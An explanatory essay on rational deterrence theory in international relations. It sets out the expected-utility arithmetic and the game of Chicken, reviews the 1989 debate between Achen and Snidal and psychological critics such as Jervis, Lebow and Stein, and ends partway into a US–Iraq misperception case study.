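# The rational deterrence debate and its psychological critics

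## Deterrence and the model of a rational challenger

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by threatening costs that outweigh the gains. States practised it long before anyone had a theory of it. The theory dates from the years after 1945, when American scholars began to ask how a country could keep a rival from starting a nuclear war. Rational deterrence theory, as it is called, is a family of theories that explain whether a threat succeeds or fails by the cost-benefit choices of the two sides. Since the 1970s, political scientists including Robert Jervis, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein have disputed it using case histories and psychology. They argue that leaders often misread threats or talk themselves out of believing them. The theory's supporters, notably Achen and Snidal in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies* (1989), replied that the case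 histories do not refute it.

### The terms

The challenger is the side considering using force to change the status quo, and the defender is the side threatening to resist. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev threatened the Western position in Berlin in late 1958, the Soviet Union was the challenger, and the United States, with its allies, was the defender.

A threat's credibility is the probability the challenger assigns to the defender carrying it out. The American threat to defend Berlin was open to doubt because the city lay deep inside East Germany among far stronger Warsaw Pact forces. *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution 30 Years Later*, a book review roundtable, recalls that American planners struggled with what the president would do if those forces destroyed an American division on the autobahn to Berlin, and whether he would use nuclear weapons.

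General deterrence discourages challenges, as the United States hoped its nuclear arsenal would do day to day during the Cold War. Immediate deterrence stops an attack after a challenger has made its move, as the United States tried to do in 1954–55, when China confronted it over the offshore islands of Quemoy and Matsu. The political scientist Patrick Morgan drew this distinction in 1977, and it affects how cases are judged. Paul Huth, who compiled a well-known list of deterrence cases, counted the Quemoy and Matsu crisis as a success. Zagare and Kilgour point out in *Perfect Deterrence* (2000) that a challenge had occurred, so general deterrence had already failed before immediate deterrence could succeed.

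Extended deterrence is a threat meant to protect a third party rather than the defender's own territory. The United States sent troops to Saudi Arabia for this purpose in 1990, after Iraq seized Kuwait. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, adds that the war with Iraq arguably happened because Washington had made no serious threat on Kuwait's behalf before the invasion.

### From Brodie to the third wave

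Bernard Brodie, usually considered the founder of deterrence theory, wrote in 1946 that the chief purpose of armed forces had so far been to win wars and must now be to avert them. In the 1950s William Kaufmann worked out what this would require. As *Deterrence Theory* (Quackenbush 2010) restates the requirements, a state must persuade potential attackers that it has an effective military capability, that it could impose unacceptable costs, and that it would carry out its threat if attacked. Albert Wohlstetter likewise argued that having the weapons was not enough in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, written at RAND at the end of the decade to counter the belief that nuclear arsenals on both sides produced a stalemate by themselves. He thought deterrence in the 1960s would be "neither inevitable nor impossible" and its conditions stringent. Thomas Schelling, an economist, and Glenn Snyder,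 a political scientist, then developed what became the core of the theory, an analysis of how two sides bargain when each can ruin the other.

Jervis (1979), in *Deterrence Theory Revisited*, divided this history into three waves. Brodie and a few contemporaries formed the first, just after Hiroshima. The second came in the 1950s and 1960s with Schelling, Snyder and others, who worked mainly by deduction and often used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Scholars in the third wave, which was still under way when Jervis wrote, checked those deductions against the historical record by studying when and how deterrence had failed. The best-known example is Alexander George and Richard Smoke's *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974).

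Jervis criticized deterrence theory but did not reject it. He called it the most important American theory of international relations because it explained so much with so little. But he complained that nobody knew where it stopped applying, that it did not explain how to change an adversary's motives, and that it left out rewards. He also thought the third wave had shown that earlier writers gave too much weight to commitment and too little to how much each side cared about the issue in dispute. Snyder was one of the few second-wave writers to have seen this.

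### The challenger's arithmetic

In the simplest form of the classical theory, as Fearon lays it out, a challenger decides whether to attack, and a defender decides whether to fight if attacked. The challenger has to choose without knowing what the defender will do.

In 1959, Daniel Ellsberg proposed a way to handle that uncertainty. Each side knows how much it values each possible outcome. It uses intelligence reports, past experience or a hunch to estimate the probability of each action the other side might take. It then acts as if it were maximising expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

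Suppose that a successful challenge is worth 10 to the challenger, that a resisted one costs it 20, and that the status quo is worth 0. Let *p* be the probability of resistance as the challenger sees it. Attacking then has an expected value of

10 × (1 − *p*) − 20 × *p* = 10 − 30*p*

and this beats the status quo only if *p* is below one third. A challenger that puts the chance of resistance at 20 per cent expects to gain 4, and attacks. At 50 per cent it expects to lose 5, and stays at home. Ellsberg's name for the break-even point is the critical risk, the highest risk of conflict that a side will tolerate before it gives way.

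More generally, if success is worth *G*, resistance means a loss of *C* and the status quo is worth *S*, the challenger attacks when *p* is below (*G* − *S*) / (*G* + *C*). Changing one value at a time shows how each affects the threshold.

| Case | Success | Resisted challenge | Status quo | Challenger attacks if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base example | 10 | −20 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Costlier war | 10 | −40 | 0 | 1/5 |
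| Ruinous war | 10 | −1,000 | 0 | about 1/100 |
| More comfortable status quo | 10 | −20 | 4 | 1/5 |
| Painful status quo | 10 | −20 | −10 | 2/3 |

Snyder's catalogue of crisis tactics, which Zagare and Kilgour summarise, covers ways to change the same quantities. Accommodative moves make cooperation more attractive to the opponent, and coercive moves make defiance less attractive. Commitment tactics don't change the payoffs but are meant to raise *p*, the opponent's estimate of the probability that the side using them will stand firm.

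As the last row of the table shows, a challenger that is suffering under the status quo will run a risk that a contented one would refuse, even if the defender's threat is the same. If the challenger values the status quo at less than −20, no probability of resistance will deter it, since even a war that goes badly is an improvement. Zagare, in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, says that such a threat lacks capability, meaning that it does not hurt the challenger enough to change its decision. He accuses classical theorists of focusing on the defender's threat and overlooking the value of the status quo.

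The probability *p* is the challenger's belief about the chance of resistance, and it can be wrong. Suppose the true chance is 60 per cent but the challenger believes it is 20. Attacking has a true expected value of −8, but the challenger calculates an expected gain of 4. It therefore attacks and probably meets resistance, although it calculated correctly from what it believed. So a war that began with a misjudgement is not in itself evidence against the model. The calculation does not explain how the challenger arrived at 20 per cent, however, and the psychological critics later concentrated on that gap.

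### The defender's difficulty

The row for a ruinous war shows why many theorists were so confident in nuclear deterrence. If resistance means devastation, a 1% chance of resistance is enough to deter a challenger. Kenneth Waltz and others whom Zagare and Kilgour call structural deterrence theorists concluded that deliberate war between two states with secure arsenals was nearly impossible.

But the same war would also ruin the defender. Suppose that, in the base example, the defender loses 10 if it concedes and 20 if it fights. Before the attack, it wants the challenger to believe that it will fight. After the attack, fighting would only make its own position worse, so it concedes. A challenger that knows these figures sets *p* at zero and attacks to gain the 10. The problem is most severe in extended deterrence, where the defender must be willing to suffer for somebody else's territory.

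Theorists of the second wave usually illustrated this with the game of Chicken. The name comes from a dare in which two teenagers drive at each other. The first to swerve loses face, but if neither swerves, both get their worst outcome. In a confrontation between states, cooperating means leaving the status quo alone and defecting means trying to overturn it. Each cell below ranks the outcome for State A and then for State B, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

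| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | Status quo (3, 3) | B wins (2, 4) |
| **A defects** | A wins (4, 2) | Conflict (1, 1) |

A does best to defect if it is sure that B will cooperate, and to cooperate if it is sure that B will defect. When A is unsure, it can use Ellsberg's calculation to compare the expected utility of each choice. To illustrate, Zagare and Kilgour treat the ranks as utilities. If there is a 40 per cent chance that B defects, A expects 2.6 from cooperating and 2.8 from defecting, so it defects. A's critical risk, the chance of B defecting above which A does better to cooperate, is 50 per cent.

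Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. If neither side randomizes, Chicken has two equilibria, and in each one side wins and the other gives way. The status quo, in which both states cooperate, is not an equilibrium because either state could do better by defecting alone. This is awkward for a theory meant to explain why the status quo between the superpowers had lasted.

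Schelling and others offered two ways out. One is commitment, in which the defender makes itself unable to back down, even if it would like to, and makes sure that the challenger knows. An obvious drawback is that the challenger can do the same. Quackenbush's deeper objection is that "the challenger holds back and the defender would fight" is a Nash equilibrium only because the challenger never tests the defender. If the challenger attacked anyway, a defender that still had any choice would concede. The commitment threat therefore fails Reinhard Selten's stricter standard of 1975, subgame perfection, which requires each choice to be the best one available at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches.

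The other way out is what Schelling called the threat that leaves something to chance. A defender that would never deliberately start a nuclear war may still take steps that could end in one. Suppose it answers a challenge with a military alert that carries a one-in-four risk of war and otherwise ends with the challenger's withdrawal. On the figures above, the defender would lose 5 on average by ordering the alert, a quarter of 20, and 10 by conceding, so it does better to order the alert. The challenger now expects to lose 5 by challenging and does better to leave the status quo alone. This result depends on the assumption that the challenger withdraws. If it doesn't, the defender must raise the risk again, and the crisis becomes what Schelling called a competition in risk taking. In Ellsberg's model, the side with the higher critical risk wins, other things being equal, though a later model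 by Robert Powell suggested the opposite.

Zagare objects that the theory is inconsistent. If conflict is the worst outcome for both sides, a rational state never carries out its threat to fight, yet the opponent is supposed to hold back for fear that it will. Anyone who explains the long superpower peace with the game of Chicken must therefore assume that states are rational when they are being deterred and irrational when they are deterring others. Zagare quotes a similar point from Christopher Achen, who defended the theory against the psychologists. Achen argues that rational deterrence theory has to assume that nations sometimes do not act rationally in their own interest, so it does not rely too heavily on rational choice.

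This objection seems right against the pure commitment threat. It has less force against threats left to chance, because Powell showed that these can deter in an equilibrium that satisfies Selten's standard. Whether crises can escape everyone's control remains a question of fact. Quackenbush thinks the evidence that they can is poor, since the usual example of an accidental war is 1914, and the historian Marc Trachtenberg found very little basis for the claim that statesmen lost control of events then. That weakens the example, but a single war cannot settle the general question, and a challenger may hold back simply because it believes that a crisis could escape control.

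Zagare and Kilgour prefer to drop the assumption that conflict is always the worst outcome. Some defenders would rather fight than concede. In the running example, a defender that loses 10 by conceding and only 5 by fighting will resist without having to commit itself in advance. The challenger may not know which kind of defender it faces, and later models of bargaining centre on this kind of private information. If the challenger thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the defender would fight, *p* is above the threshold and the status quo holds.

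Allowing preferences to vary also yields some results that the classical picture had hidden. Zagare analyses a game in which the challenger, after meeting resistance, has a last chance to back down. If war is the worst outcome for both sides, the challenger would back down at that point. The defender can foresee this and so would resist, and the challenger, foreseeing a humiliation, never makes its demand. Deterrence succeeds even though the defender would rather concede than fight. Zagare counts a threat as credible only if the defender prefers war to concession, so in his strict usage this threat is not credible. The challenger nevertheless fully expects resistance, which is all that credibility in the ordinary sense requires.

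### What the theory does and does not claim

Much of the later dispute comes from treating three claims as one: that leaders calculate, that they behave as if they did, and that threats usually work.

The claim that leaders calculate is about how they and their cabinets reach decisions. A leader who is rational in this procedural sense gathers the available information, compares the options with their costs and chances of success, and picks the best. Morgan and others have shown that leaders seldom do this in a crisis, when time is short, information about the opponent is limited and emotions are strong.

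Most deterrence theorists say they assume only instrumental rationality, which means that people choose the action they expect to serve their goals. In *Deterrence Theory, Then and Now*, Zagare (2013) counts actors as rational even if their goals are wrong-headed or emotional, their information is false and the result is disastrous. He admits that this definition is a tautology but considers it a very useful one. Quackenbush goes further and says it is immensely difficult, perhaps impossible, to show that any particular action is rational or irrational, which is why theorists simply assume rationality.

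This is a good defence against the evidence of muddled deliberation, but if every action is rational by assumption, the success or failure of a threat is not evidence for or against the theory. To test the theory, one has to specify payoffs and beliefs before looking at the outcome. Once the values 10, 20 and 0 are fixed, for example, the model makes the falsifiable prediction that a challenger will call off its attack if its estimate of the chance of resistance rises from 20 to 50 per cent.

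Neither kind of rationality determines whether threats usually work. If all challengers were perfectly rational but put the chance of resistance at 20 per cent, threats would fail every time, while a threat might well succeed against a frightened leader who calculated nothing. The success rate has to be established from the historical record, and researchers who looked at the same crises have reached very different totals. Jervis observed that policy-makers adopted the theory's recommendations when there was little evidence that its propositions were valid.

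The critics' main objection concerns how a challenger's leaders respond to threats, which is a separate issue from the as-if claim and the success rate. As Fearon summarises Lebow and Stein's position, a challenger with a strong motive to act has leaders prone to particular biases, which make them ignore the defender's counterthreats or react to them violently. If so, *p* no longer changes when the defender wants it to, and the arithmetic gives no guidance even if it is correct. A defender could do everything the theory recommends, and make resistance so likely that any detached observer would put it well above one third, yet the challenger's leaders might not see this, or might see it and act anyway.

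## The 1989 exchange over theory and case studies

The claim that strongly motivated leaders ignore threats rested on histories of crises. In January 1989, Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal argued in *World Politics* that such histories could not test rational deterrence theory. George and Smoke, Jervis, and Lebow and Stein each replied, and George Downs of Princeton commented on both sides.

Achen and Snidal thought case studies were more efficient than any other method at finding the variables that matter and at suggesting generalisations for a theory to explain. But they objected that George and Smoke, Lebow and others had treated a handful of crises as a test that rational deterrence theory had failed.

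### The attacks that never happened

Lebow and Stein worked mostly with failures of deterrence because failures leave more evidence. A failure leads to a crisis or a war, after which participants write memoirs and governments hold inquiries, while a success may involve only a leader dropping an idea that few people knew about. Achen and Snidal objected that choosing cases by the outcome one is trying to explain, which methodologists call selection on the dependent variable, biases any conclusion about how often or why deterrence fails.

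Suppose that leaders consider 100 attacks, each against a defender that has threatened to resist. In 90 cases the threat persuades them to quietly abandon the plan. The other 10 attacks go ahead, and a historian who studies them finds that in 8 the attacker had misread the defender. Every case the historian studied was a failure of deterrence, although threats worked 90 per cent of the time.

The 8 out of 10 is weak evidence that misperception defeats deterrence until we know how common misperception was among the 90 leaders who held back. Here are three possibilities for that rate.

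| Leaders who misread the defender, among the 90 who held back | Share attacking among all who misread the defender | Share attacking among all who read it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 of 17 (47%) | 2 of 83 (2%) |
| 72 | 8 of 80 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| 85 | 8 of 93 (9%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |

The historian's ten cases are the same in all three rows, but the relationship between misperception and attack changes. If only 9 of the 90 had misread the defender, misperception goes with a far higher risk of attack. If 72 had, it makes no difference to the risk. If 85 had, leaders who misread the defender were less likely to attack than leaders who read it correctly, which is possible because a leader can also overrate an opponent's resolve and hold back by mistake.

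The critics knew of the difficulty. In *Rational Deterrence*, Jervis (1989) pointed to earlier discussions of it, including passages in his own books and in George and Smoke's. Lebow accepted that explanations drawn from failures stay tentative until somebody checks them against successes. Jervis credits Bruce Bueno de Mesquita with one way around the problem, which is to look only for necessary conditions. If no attack ever occurs without misperception, a scholar can learn this by studying only attacks. But a condition can be present in every attack and also in every abandoned plan, so finding it may not show what distinguishes the two.

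George and Smoke had proposed a necessary condition in 1974. With very few exceptions, they wrote, a state challenges deterrence only if it believes it can calculate the risks and avoid the unacceptable ones. Achen and Snidal doubted that this condition challenged the rational model or even added to it. They had a point, since a state that attacks because it thinks the risk is acceptable behaves like the challenger in Ellsberg's arithmetic.

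Scholars also disagreed about which cases were failures. In 1958 China again confronted the United States over Quemoy. Achen and Snidal note that Bruce Russett counted this crisis as a deterrence success, George and Smoke counted it as a failure, and Lebow left it out because he judged it not acute enough.

Achen and Snidal preferred studies that include pairs of states at peace as well as pairs at war. One of their examples was Erich Weede's work on whether states allied with the same superpower fought each other less often. They conceded that such samples include many pairs that never had a quarrel, but argued that including them makes deterrence look weaker than it is. If a common alliance appears to lower the chance of war by 10 percentage points, and half the pairs never had hostile intentions, then the whole difference comes from the other half, where the true effect must be 20 points.

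This correction assumes that friendly pairs are equally common with and without an alliance, which seems doubtful because friendly states are more likely to become allies. Suppose 80 of 100 allied pairs are friendly, but only 20 of 100 unallied pairs are. Suppose also that friendly pairs never fight and a quarter of hostile pairs do, whether or not they are allied. Then 5 per cent of the allied pairs and 20 per cent of the unallied pairs go to war, so the alliance appears to prevent war although it has no effect. Counting peaceful cases removes the bias in the historian's ten wars, but the peace may still have causes other than deterrence.

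### Theory that does not describe thought

The psychological critics had also argued from how leaders think, and their histories are full of decision-makers who ignore intelligence reports or never ask what the other side wants. Achen and Snidal answered that rational deterrence theory is about what leaders do. It doesn't require anyone to calculate expected utility, so long as choices follow the axioms of rational choice. One such axiom is that someone who prefers peace to war, and war to surrender, also prefers peace to surrender. Achen and Snidal said they disagreed with each other about whether leaders often calculate expected utility, but that either view was consistent with the theory.

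This "as if" defence goes back to the economist Milton Friedman, who argued in 1953 that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions. Achen and Snidal repeat a familiar comparison with athletes, who can play a ball as if they had solved the equations for its flight, though few could write them down.

Jervis thought the comparison with athletes did not really help. Statesmen act in far more complex situations, have many fewer occasions to learn from, and rarely get unambiguous feedback. A tennis player sees at once where the ball landed, but a president whose opponent did not attack may never learn whether the threat was the reason.

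Competition between states might leave only governments that act as if they knew deterrence theory, if states that chose badly disappeared. Jervis was cautious about this idea too, because useful traits do not appear automatically and useless ones can survive when competition is not harsh enough. He also pointed out that if learning the theory had changed policy, as Achen and Snidal claimed, officials could not already have been behaving as if they knew it.

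Achen and Snidal also looked past leaders' thoughts for the more practical reason that the evidence about them is poor. A test that relies on what leaders reported wanting tests both the theory and the honesty of the reports. This hardly matters when people have little reason to distort, as when voters tell a pollster which candidate they prefer, but it matters a great deal in a politician's memoirs. To show how easily a scholar can produce an account of a leader's reasoning, Achen and Snidal wrote a hypothetical reconstruction of President Kennedy's thinking that made it look rational. They warned readers not to take it as support for their theory, because all such reconstructions are flimsy without other evidence.

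Achen and Snidal also defended unrealistic assumptions by appeal to physics. Terry Moe had argued in 1979 that natural scientists build their abstractions from observation, whereas rational choice theorists put the causal process in by assumption. Achen and Snidal replied that Moe was wrong to compare rational choice with Galileo's law, which is a generalisation from observations. The right comparison, they argued, was with Newton's theory, which explains Galileo's law and, like rational choice, has a causal structure built in. Their reply is fair as a point about the form of theories, but astronomers can measure a planet's position and check it against Newton's equations, and there is no comparable measurement of how much a leader values an island or fears a war.

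Under the "as if" defence, therefore, the minutes of confused cabinet meetings do not refute the theory. But the defence gives no reason to expect confused cabinets to behave as careful ones would. Evidence for that has to come from what the cabinets did.

### What case research can do

In *Deterrence and Foreign Policy*, George and Smoke (1989) quoted Achen and Snidal's compliments with some satisfaction, including the statement that "analytic theory cannot do without case studies". But they objected that nobody had said how to measure the terms of rational deterrence theory, so it could not predict the outcome of the individual case a government faces when it tries to deter an attack.

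George and Smoke quoted, with evident scepticism, a footnote containing an admission by their opponents, Achen and Snidal. In it, Achen and Snidal reported the political scientist Harrison Wagner's remark that "the rational theory of deterrence" does not exist, because nobody had yet worked out a fully satisfactory game in which the challenger is unsure what the defender wants. They were still confident that the main conclusions were foreseeable, much as people could believe Newton's laws before physicists understood gravity.

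Their own alternative was George's method of structured, focused comparison, in which the researcher asks the same questions of a small number of cases. Levy, in *Deterrence & Coercive Diplomacy*, thinks the 1974 book is probably still the best illustration of the method in practice. George and Smoke wanted it because different causal processes can lead to similar deterrence failures, a feature they called equifinality. One challenger may doubt that the defender will fight, while another may believe the threat but find its present position unbearable. A scholar who lumps the two together and looks for a universal cause of failure will probably find none, so George and Smoke looked for generalisations that hold only under stated conditions.

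This partly answers the objection about selection. Ten failures can show a particular way that threats fail, though not how often they fail. We learn something useful by tracing how one challenger got round a commitment, even if ninety others gave up.

George and Smoke also complained that deductive theorists gave the challenger too few choices. A state that wants to change the status quo can often do so in several ways. In the base example, the challenger calls off an invasion if it puts the chance of resistance at 50 per cent. But suppose it could instead seize a border post, gaining 3 if the defender does nothing and losing 1 if the defender resists. At the same 50 per cent, the seizure has an expected value of 1, so the challenger goes ahead. The threat has deterred the invasion but not the seizure, and a scholar will record a success or a failure depending on which act he had in mind.

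George and Smoke's last complaint, which Jervis had made ten years earlier, was that deterrence theorists had neglected positive inducements. Schelling had mentioned only briefly that promises matter as well as threats. George and Smoke wanted a broader theory of influence in which a defender could also discourage a challenge by offering something. An expected-utility model supports their point and can easily include inducements. At a 25 per cent chance of resistance, the base challenger expects to gain 2.5 from invading, and so invades. If the defender offers a trade agreement that raises the value of the status quo to 4, the challenger does better not to invade, even though the threat is no stronger. The neglect was therefore a habit of the people who used such models. George and Smoke acknowledged that Lebow and Stein were making a related case for reassurance.

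### Which findings count against rationality

Jervis's main contribution was to ask which rational theory the case studies contradicted. He argued that many of their findings contradict the deterrence theory of the 1950s and 1960s but are consistent with some other theory of rational deterrence. An attack by a weaker state, for example, looks puzzling if one assumes that states attack when they see an easy gain. But Jervis observes that many wars began because leaders believed they were choosing between war now and war later. A leader who expects to fight in five years on worse terms may be rational to fight today. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, that expectation lowers the value of the status quo and raises the critical risk.

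Other findings fit no rational theory, because the leaders' choices are inconsistent. Jervis drew here on experiments by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In the best known, people chose between two programmes against a disease. Most picked the safe programme when the experimenters stated the results as lives saved, but the gamble when they stated the same results as deaths. No set of values can account for both choices. If a challenger's leaders chose this way, the same threat would deter them or fail to depending on whether their advisers called the status quo peace or surrender.

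Jervis also argued that policies are often worse than the alternatives. This is harder to establish than inconsistency. On a strict reading of expected-utility theory, the chosen policy must be the best one, and a scholar can check this only by estimating what every other policy would have produced. Jervis recognised that most researchers settle for asking whether a policy was an adequate means to the leader's goals. A policy can pass that test and still be far from the best, so many apparent confirmations of rationality are weak.

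Jervis's most damaging point is that values, beliefs and calculations are exogenous to rational theories. A theorist can work out what a challenger will do, but only after getting its goals and its estimate of the defender from outside the theory. He mentions that strategists disagree over whether decision-makers care about absolute or relative gains and losses. If a war would kill 20 million of a country's people and 40 million of its rival's, a leader who looks at his own country's losses sees a catastrophe, while one who looks at the gap between the two sides may see an advantage. Both can be rational, but a threat that terrifies one may fail against the other, and a government cannot use deterrence theory to work out which kind of leader it faces.

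This makes much of the explanation depend on the kind of research that Achen and Snidal had ranked below theory. If a threat's success depends on what leaders believe, researchers have to find out what those beliefs are and why leaders hold them. The beliefs may still be rational, so a historian has to distinguish mistakes caused by false information from wishful thinking before offering a psychological explanation.

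### Four assumptions and a verdict

Lebow and Stein (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory*, went further than the other critics. They argued that rational choice predicts nothing about strategy until someone adds auxiliary assumptions about what people want and what constrains them. Deterrence theorists claim to supply these, and generally make four assumptions about the leaders who start challenges:

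1. They are instrumentally rational.
2. They are risk-prone and seek to maximise gains. A risk-prone leader prefers a gamble to a certain outcome of the same expected value, such as an even chance of winning or losing 10 to the certainty of 0.
3. They are free of domestic constraints, so that no rebellious army or angry public pushes them towards a war they would otherwise avoid.
4. They can correctly identify themselves as challengers or defenders.

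Lebow and Stein argued that the evidence from cases contradicts these assumptions, and they called rational deterrence theories "poorly specified theories about nonexistent decision makers operating in nonexistent environments". They said that challengers who gamble for gain are relatively uncommon, citing Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba, Japan's attack in 1941 and Anwar Sadat's war of 1973 as attempts to avoid a loss. They also argued that some leaders calculate as the theory expects but then act against its predictions, and that most consider factors that deterrence theorists leave out.

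Of the four assumptions, only instrumental rationality is essential to the expected-utility model that Achen and Snidal defended. The model works whether a leader fears losses or wants gains, since either kind of leader can place a low or high value on the status quo. It can also include domestic pressure, if the theorist counts a likely coup as one of the consequences of doing nothing. Mistaken roles are harder to include. If both states believe they are defending the status quo, each will see the other's deterrent threat as a challenge and may respond with a threat of its own, a possibility that a model with one challenger and one defender leaves out.

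Lebow and Stein answered the charge that they were attacking details by arguing that if the theorist can add whatever goals and pressures a case requires, the theory will fit every case after the event. They drew on a review of expected-utility research by Paul Schoemaker, who complained that researchers explain away indirect evidence against the theory and discount direct evidence against its axioms. They also gave an example that is hard to classify. In May 1967 Egypt's minister of war, Shams al-Din Badran, estimated that his forces could handle an intervention by the American Sixth Fleet on Israel's side. Lebow and Stein asked whether Achen and Snidal would call this a pathology outside the theory's scope or a miscalculation of the kind that makes its predictions fail.

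If Badran's estimate is entered in the model as a very low cost of resistance, the model implies that a threat of American intervention will not deter him. That is correct, but of little use to a government that had to judge in advance whether such a threat would work. The example supports Lebow and Stein's claim that the theory is badly specified, but it does not show how common Badran's reasoning is among ministers of war.

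Their claim that gain-seeking challengers are uncommon is also open to selection bias. Although it concerns states that did attack, a sample of attacks leaves out the challengers whom threats deterred. Suppose that 80 of the 100 leaders in the constructed example were opportunists and 20 were desperate. If threats stopped 78 of the opportunists and 12 of the desperate, only 2 of the 10 attacks would be by opportunists. The historian would conclude that opportunists hardly exist, even though they were the majority and deterrence had worked on almost all of them. Fearon later built a general argument on this kind of self-selection.

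### Where the two sides needed each other

Downs (1989), in *The Rational Deterrence Debate*, thought that rational deterrence theory would not describe the world until its users either eliminated the biases that case researchers had found or built them into the models. Downs also thought the psychologists would find it hard to work out what those biases mean for strategy without something like formal methods.

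Suppose a challenger's leaders always halve the true chance that the defender will resist. On the base figures, a 50 per cent chance of resistance would deter an unbiased challenger, but these leaders see 25 per cent and attack. Only a true probability above two thirds would stop them. A case study can uncover the bias, but deriving the two-thirds threshold requires a model. A more elaborate model is needed to work out what happens when the defender knows about the bias and mobilises early to compensate, and the challenger wonders whether the mobilisation is preparation for an attack. Downs pointed out that biases might also arise because a state is not a single actor, and he cited proposals for reducing them by reforming how governments decide. One was George's "multiple advocacy", in which advisers argue for competing options in front of the leader.

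Achen and Snidal had the better argument about selection. None of the critics could calculate a failure rate from a list of failures, and Collier and Mahoney later cited the 1989 article alongside standard works on selection bias. But Achen and Snidal were too harsh in calling the case-study tests "so biased as to be useless". One well-documented failure can refute the claim that a clear and credible threat always works, and several can show different ways such threats fail. Few deterrence theorists claimed that such threats always work, but governments sometimes act as though they do.

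The critics had the stronger argument about the theory's content. Achen and Snidal called rational deterrence the only intellectually powerful theory available, and perhaps it was, but they left others to supply the values and beliefs it depends on. The symposium could not establish how often leaders who held back had misread their opponents, or whether leaders who attacked made larger errors than poor information would explain. Jervis added that political preferences drove many of the seemingly scientific arguments, because deterrence was central to American foreign policy.

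The quarrel continued despite better lists of cases. Within a year Lebow and Stein were disputing Huth and Russett's data. *Rational Deterrence Theory Revisited* (1995), a progress report on the debate, found that cumulative knowledge was still elusive and that each side had evidence for its own reading of events. One of its examples is the Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser, who reportedly put the chance of an Israeli attack in 1967 at 80 to 100 per cent. He made that estimate just before Israel struck, so it does not show that he saw the danger earlier in the crisis, when Israel was trying to deter him, and carried on regardless.

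## Case studies of misperception and cognitive bias

A challenger acts on its own estimate of the chance of resistance, so a threat can fail even when the defender fully means it. In the earlier example, the true chance was 60 per cent, but the challenger believed it was 20 and attacked. Jervis gave the best-known account of how such misjudgments arise. He set it out at length in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), applied it to deterrence in *Deterrence and Perception* (1982), and returned to it in *Psychology and Deterrence* (1985), written with Lebow and Stein. Much of his account concerns unmotivated biases, which come from ordinary mental shortcuts whatever the person wishes were true, as distinct from motivated biases, which serve a need.

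### From signal to estimate

Deterrence can go wrong first in how leaders send signals. They generally believe that their own intentions are clear, especially when they don't plan to expand, so they signal too faintly or not at all. American leaders made no great effort to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba in 1962 because they thought Moscow already knew that they would not tolerate them. They also believed, correctly, that the Soviets avoided high risks, but Jervis argues that they failed to see that the move did not look risky to Moscow. Other signals are too subtle for the other side to understand. In 1965 an American official, John McNaughton, wanted to send an airborne brigade to Vietnam instead of Marines because he thought the brigade's lack of tanks would show Hanoi that the Americans were willing to leave.

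After a state sends a deterrent signal, the target must notice it. In a 1968 article, Jervis proposed that decision-makers tend to perceive what they expect, especially when the evidence is ambiguous. A small troop movement may alarm a government that expects resistance, but a government that doesn't expect resistance may never discuss the movement.

A state can notice a signal and still misread it. In 1907–08 Theodore Roosevelt played up a quarrel with Japan, hoping that Britain would restrain Tokyo, but British officials concluded that Washington needed a warning. Jervis's 1976 book describes the more general error of seeing an opponent as more centralised and purposeful than it is. A minister's speech, a naval exercise and an ambassador's reassurance may come from three offices that never consulted one another, but an opponent who makes this error will look for a single plan behind them.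 The course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare describe the related "attribution error", in which states attribute their own aggressive acts to circumstances and other states' acts to character.

These errors can make a threat fail even if the challenger correctly judges the chance of resistance. A challenger convinced that its opponent will eventually attack places a low value on the status quo. If that value falls from 0 to −10, the challenger attacks whenever the chance of resistance is below two thirds, so the true chance of 60 per cent no longer deters it.

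Next the challenger weighs the signal against what it already believes. Suppose it starts at 20 per cent, and the defender then calls up its reserves. Suppose also that defenders who mean to fight take this step nine times in ten, and defenders who are bluffing take it three times in ten. By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the new estimate is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43

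This is still below 60 per cent but above one third, so the challenger does not attack. A challenger that fits the news to its existing belief assumes that almost any bluffer would do the same. If it thinks eight bluffers in ten would call up reserves, its estimate rises only to 22 per cent, and it attacks.

Historical analogies affect people's initial estimates. People rely more than they realise on recent events that they or their country lived through. Because the outcome of the earlier event now seems clear, they carry some of that certainty over to the new situation.

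Overconfidence affects the last step, the estimate itself. Jervis reports that when experimenters ask people for a range they are 90 per cent sure contains the right answer, the range contains it only about 75 per cent of the time. Leaders who are sure of a figure dismiss those who disagree and don't look for more information. Their confidence therefore matters before the one-shot calculation, though the arithmetic itself is the same however sure a challenger is of its 20 per cent estimate. People also avoid seeing that a policy has drawbacks as well as benefits. A leader preoccupied with what he would lose by conceding is likely to convince himself that the danger of war is slight.

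A challenger can also correctly expect the defender to fight but misjudge how long it will keep fighting. Hitler expected Britain and France to go to war in September 1939, but he doubted that they would continue once Poland had fallen. To deter him, they needed to convince him that they would fight on after early defeats, but they didn't know he doubted this.

### The United States and Iraq, 1990–2003

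Historians can rarely check for misperceptions on both sides of a conflict, but they can for the United States and Iraq, because American forces captured many of the Iraqi government's records and leaders in 2003. Duelfer and Dyson (2011), in *Chronic Misperception and International Conflict*, argue that neither country would have purposely brought about the wars of 1991 and 2003, or the hostilities in the years between, if it had known the relevant facts about the other. Charles Duelfer was deputy head of the United Nations weapons inspectors in the 1990s and later led the Iraq Survey Group, which investigated Iraq's weapons programmes after the invasion. The group's analysts questioned captured ministers and asked some of them to write about the regime's strategy. Prisoners have reasons to distort their answers, so records that the regime made for its own use are generally better evidence.

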